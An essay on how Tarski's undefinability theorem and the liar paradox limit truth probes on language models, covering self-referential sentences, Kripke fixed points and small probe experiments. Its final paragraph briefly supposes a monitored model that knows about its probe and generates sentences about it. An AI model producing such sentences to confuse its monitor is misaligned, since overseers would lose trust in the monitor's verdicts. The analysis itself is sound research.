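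Tarski turned the liar paradox into a theorem. As *Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) states it, no consistent formal system above a minimal level of expressiveness can contain a truth predicate for all its own sentences. Tarski avoids the problem by separating the object language from the metalanguage, but in probing experiments this separation is incomplete because the statements are in English, which can also describe the probe.

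### A sentence that every probe gets wrong

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma uses this overlap to argue against truth probes. He considers the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE", where "the truth probe" is the probe the researcher is about to apply.

| Probe's verdict | Is the sentence true? | Is the probe right? |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | no, because the verdict is not FALSE | no |
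| FALSE | yes, because the verdict is FALSE | no |

An actual probe doesn't produce a contradiction here, although Jansma calls this a paradox. If the researcher runs the probe and gets FALSE, she can conclude that the sentence is true and the probe is wrong. The contradiction follows only if she assumes that the probe is always right. The liar sentence, by contrast, leads to a contradiction without any assumption about a probe.

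The argument proves that any probe with only two verdicts is wrong about at least one English sentence. A second probe could classify that sentence correctly, but it would get another sentence wrong. The argument doesn't depend on the probe being linear, as Jansma points out, so it counts equally against directions and any other kind of classifier.

He also tried it on Qwen3.5-4B, training a probe on 120 labelled sentences and testing it on 36 others. The probe was 94% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.98, and made mistakes only on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". It correctly scored self-referring sentences with a clear truth value, such as "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for the paradoxical sentences were erratic.

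Jansma describes this as a very small toy example. The argument holds whatever the scores are, so the erratic scores add little to it. They also don't show that the model recognised a paradox, since a probe that fails on simple multiplication may fail on many other unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

### Leaving out sentences about truth

The safest response is to apply the T-schema only to sentences that don't mention truth. This excludes the liar sentence, but also harmless sentences such as "Kurt's last remark is true". For a probe, the researcher would also have to exclude sentences about its scores. She couldn't do this by searching for certain words, because a sentence could describe the probe as a weighted sum of numbers.

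*A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) takes a less drastic approach, counting sentences as meaningful if they involve truth in a non-circular way. The drawback is that even obvious laws of logic need a restriction. "If p and q, then q" is meaningful only if p and q are, so it can't be an axiom for every p and q.

A researcher might use the model itself to detect the sentences she should leave out. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 texts based on 17 philosophical examples, including the liar sentence. The model labelled 58 of the texts paradoxes, including eight of the 17 coherent ones. A probe did better at separating coherent texts from the rest, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Text length and word patterns gave at most 0.54.

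The probe might still have detected something other than coherence, because Lee wrote all the coherent texts as controls for the others. One of these controls was "The previous sentence is false", which has no clear truth value on its own. A filter based on this probe would make many mistakes, and would also remove contradictions such as "The object is red and not red", which a truth probe should label false.

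### Kripke's fixed points

The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed in 1975 that a language could contain its own truth predicate if some sentences had no truth value. In his method, every sentence starts with no truth value, and each round evaluates all of them using the values from the round before. An "or" sentence becomes true as soon as either part is true, even if the other part has no truth value.

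| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Paris is in France. | true | true | true |
| B: A is true. | unknown | true | true |
| C: B is not true. | unknown | unknown | false |
| D: A is true or L is true. | unknown | true | true |
| K: K is true. | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| L: L is not true. | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Further rounds change nothing, so this is a fixed point. The method gives A to D the values we expect and avoids a contradiction over L. It also leaves Bae's three sentences unknown, although they have only one solution.

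Another drawback is that we need a metalanguage to say that L is not true. We want to say this because L never becomes true, but the sentence "L is not true" is L itself, which has no value here.

A probe with a third option, giving no verdict, has the same difficulty. Consider the sentence "The probe does not give this sentence the verdict TRUE". If the probe answers TRUE, the sentence is false, and if it answers FALSE, the sentence is true. Giving no verdict avoids a wrong answer, but the sentence is then true and the probe has failed to label it TRUE.

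### Scores between 0 and 1

A probe's score can take any value between 0 and 1, which suggests another way out. If a sentence has the value x, its negation should have the value 1 − x. The liar sentence is its own negation in effect, so it needs

$$x = 1 - x$$

and x = 0.5 solves this. But the solution doesn't work for "This sentence has a score below 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is simply true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is simply false and should score 0.

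Jansma notes that one can block such sentences by allowing only claims whose value changes continuously with the score. Every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so a consistent value always exists. However, the language can then no longer state exactly whether a score is above or below a threshold, which is how researchers turn scores into verdicts. Having scores between 0 and 1 doesn't by itself make an ordinary logistic probe follow these rules.

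### Keeping as many T-sentences as possible

Only some T-sentences lead to contradictions, but the philosopher Vann McGee showed that keeping as many as consistency allows doesn't determine which to keep. Let M be the sentence "M is true if and only if Riga is in Estonia". Anyone who accepts the T-sentence for M must also accept that Riga is in Estonia, which is false.

- **If M is true**, then what it states holds, so M is true if and only if Riga is in Estonia. Since M is true, Riga is in Estonia.
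- **If M is not true**, then what it states fails. M is not true, so the "if and only if" can fail only if Riga is in Estonia.

So a single T-sentence implies that Riga is in Estonia. A similar sentence with "Riga is not in Estonia" has a T-sentence that implies the opposite. Each T-sentence is consistent by itself, but a consistent set can't contain both. The same construction works for any claim, so there are many maximal consistent sets of T-sentences that disagree with one another. Choosing between them requires knowing the facts they disagree about, such as where Riga is.

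Brocci and Leigh instead discuss a rule that keeps the T-sentences for sentences in which "true" appears only under an even number of negations. The rule excludes L, which has one negation, but also the harmless "'Riga is in Estonia' is not true". It allows K, the sentence "K is true", whose T-sentence holds whether K is true or not.

The uniqueness proof for truth predicates assumed a language without a truth predicate of its own. Without that assumption, uniqueness can fail, as it does with K. Kripke's rounds leave K out of the true sentences, but starting them with K counted as true leads to a different fixed point. The restricted T-schema holds at both fixed points, so it doesn't determine the extension of "true" even when all the ordinary facts are fixed.

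Brocci and Leigh's new theory is meant to describe the least fixed point, which counts as true only the sentences that the rounds force to be true. They allow some proofs that loop back on themselves, with a condition that prevents the loops from proving falsehoods. Everything the theory proves holds at the least fixed point, and it proves more arithmetic than the earlier theory. This makes it a more powerful account of truth in mathematics, but it assumes the facts of arithmetic, and a researcher can't use it to find which of a model's features matches them.

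### Probes for ordinary statements

The undefinability argument rules out a probe that gives the right verdict on every English sentence, including sentences about the probe itself. It doesn't limit a probe's accuracy on statements about cities, steps in a proof or faults in a program, as long as they don't refer to the probe's verdicts. Probes' errors on negation, counting and arithmetic therefore need other explanations.

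Jansma doesn't think the argument makes probes useless, and notes that mathematics has continued without serious difficulty despite similar limits. The restriction could matter slightly more if researchers used a probe to monitor a model that has information about the probe, since the model might then generate sentences about it. Most such sentences would still be harmless. For example, "The probe gave my last answer the verdict FALSE" is about an earlier verdict, which a researcher can look up.
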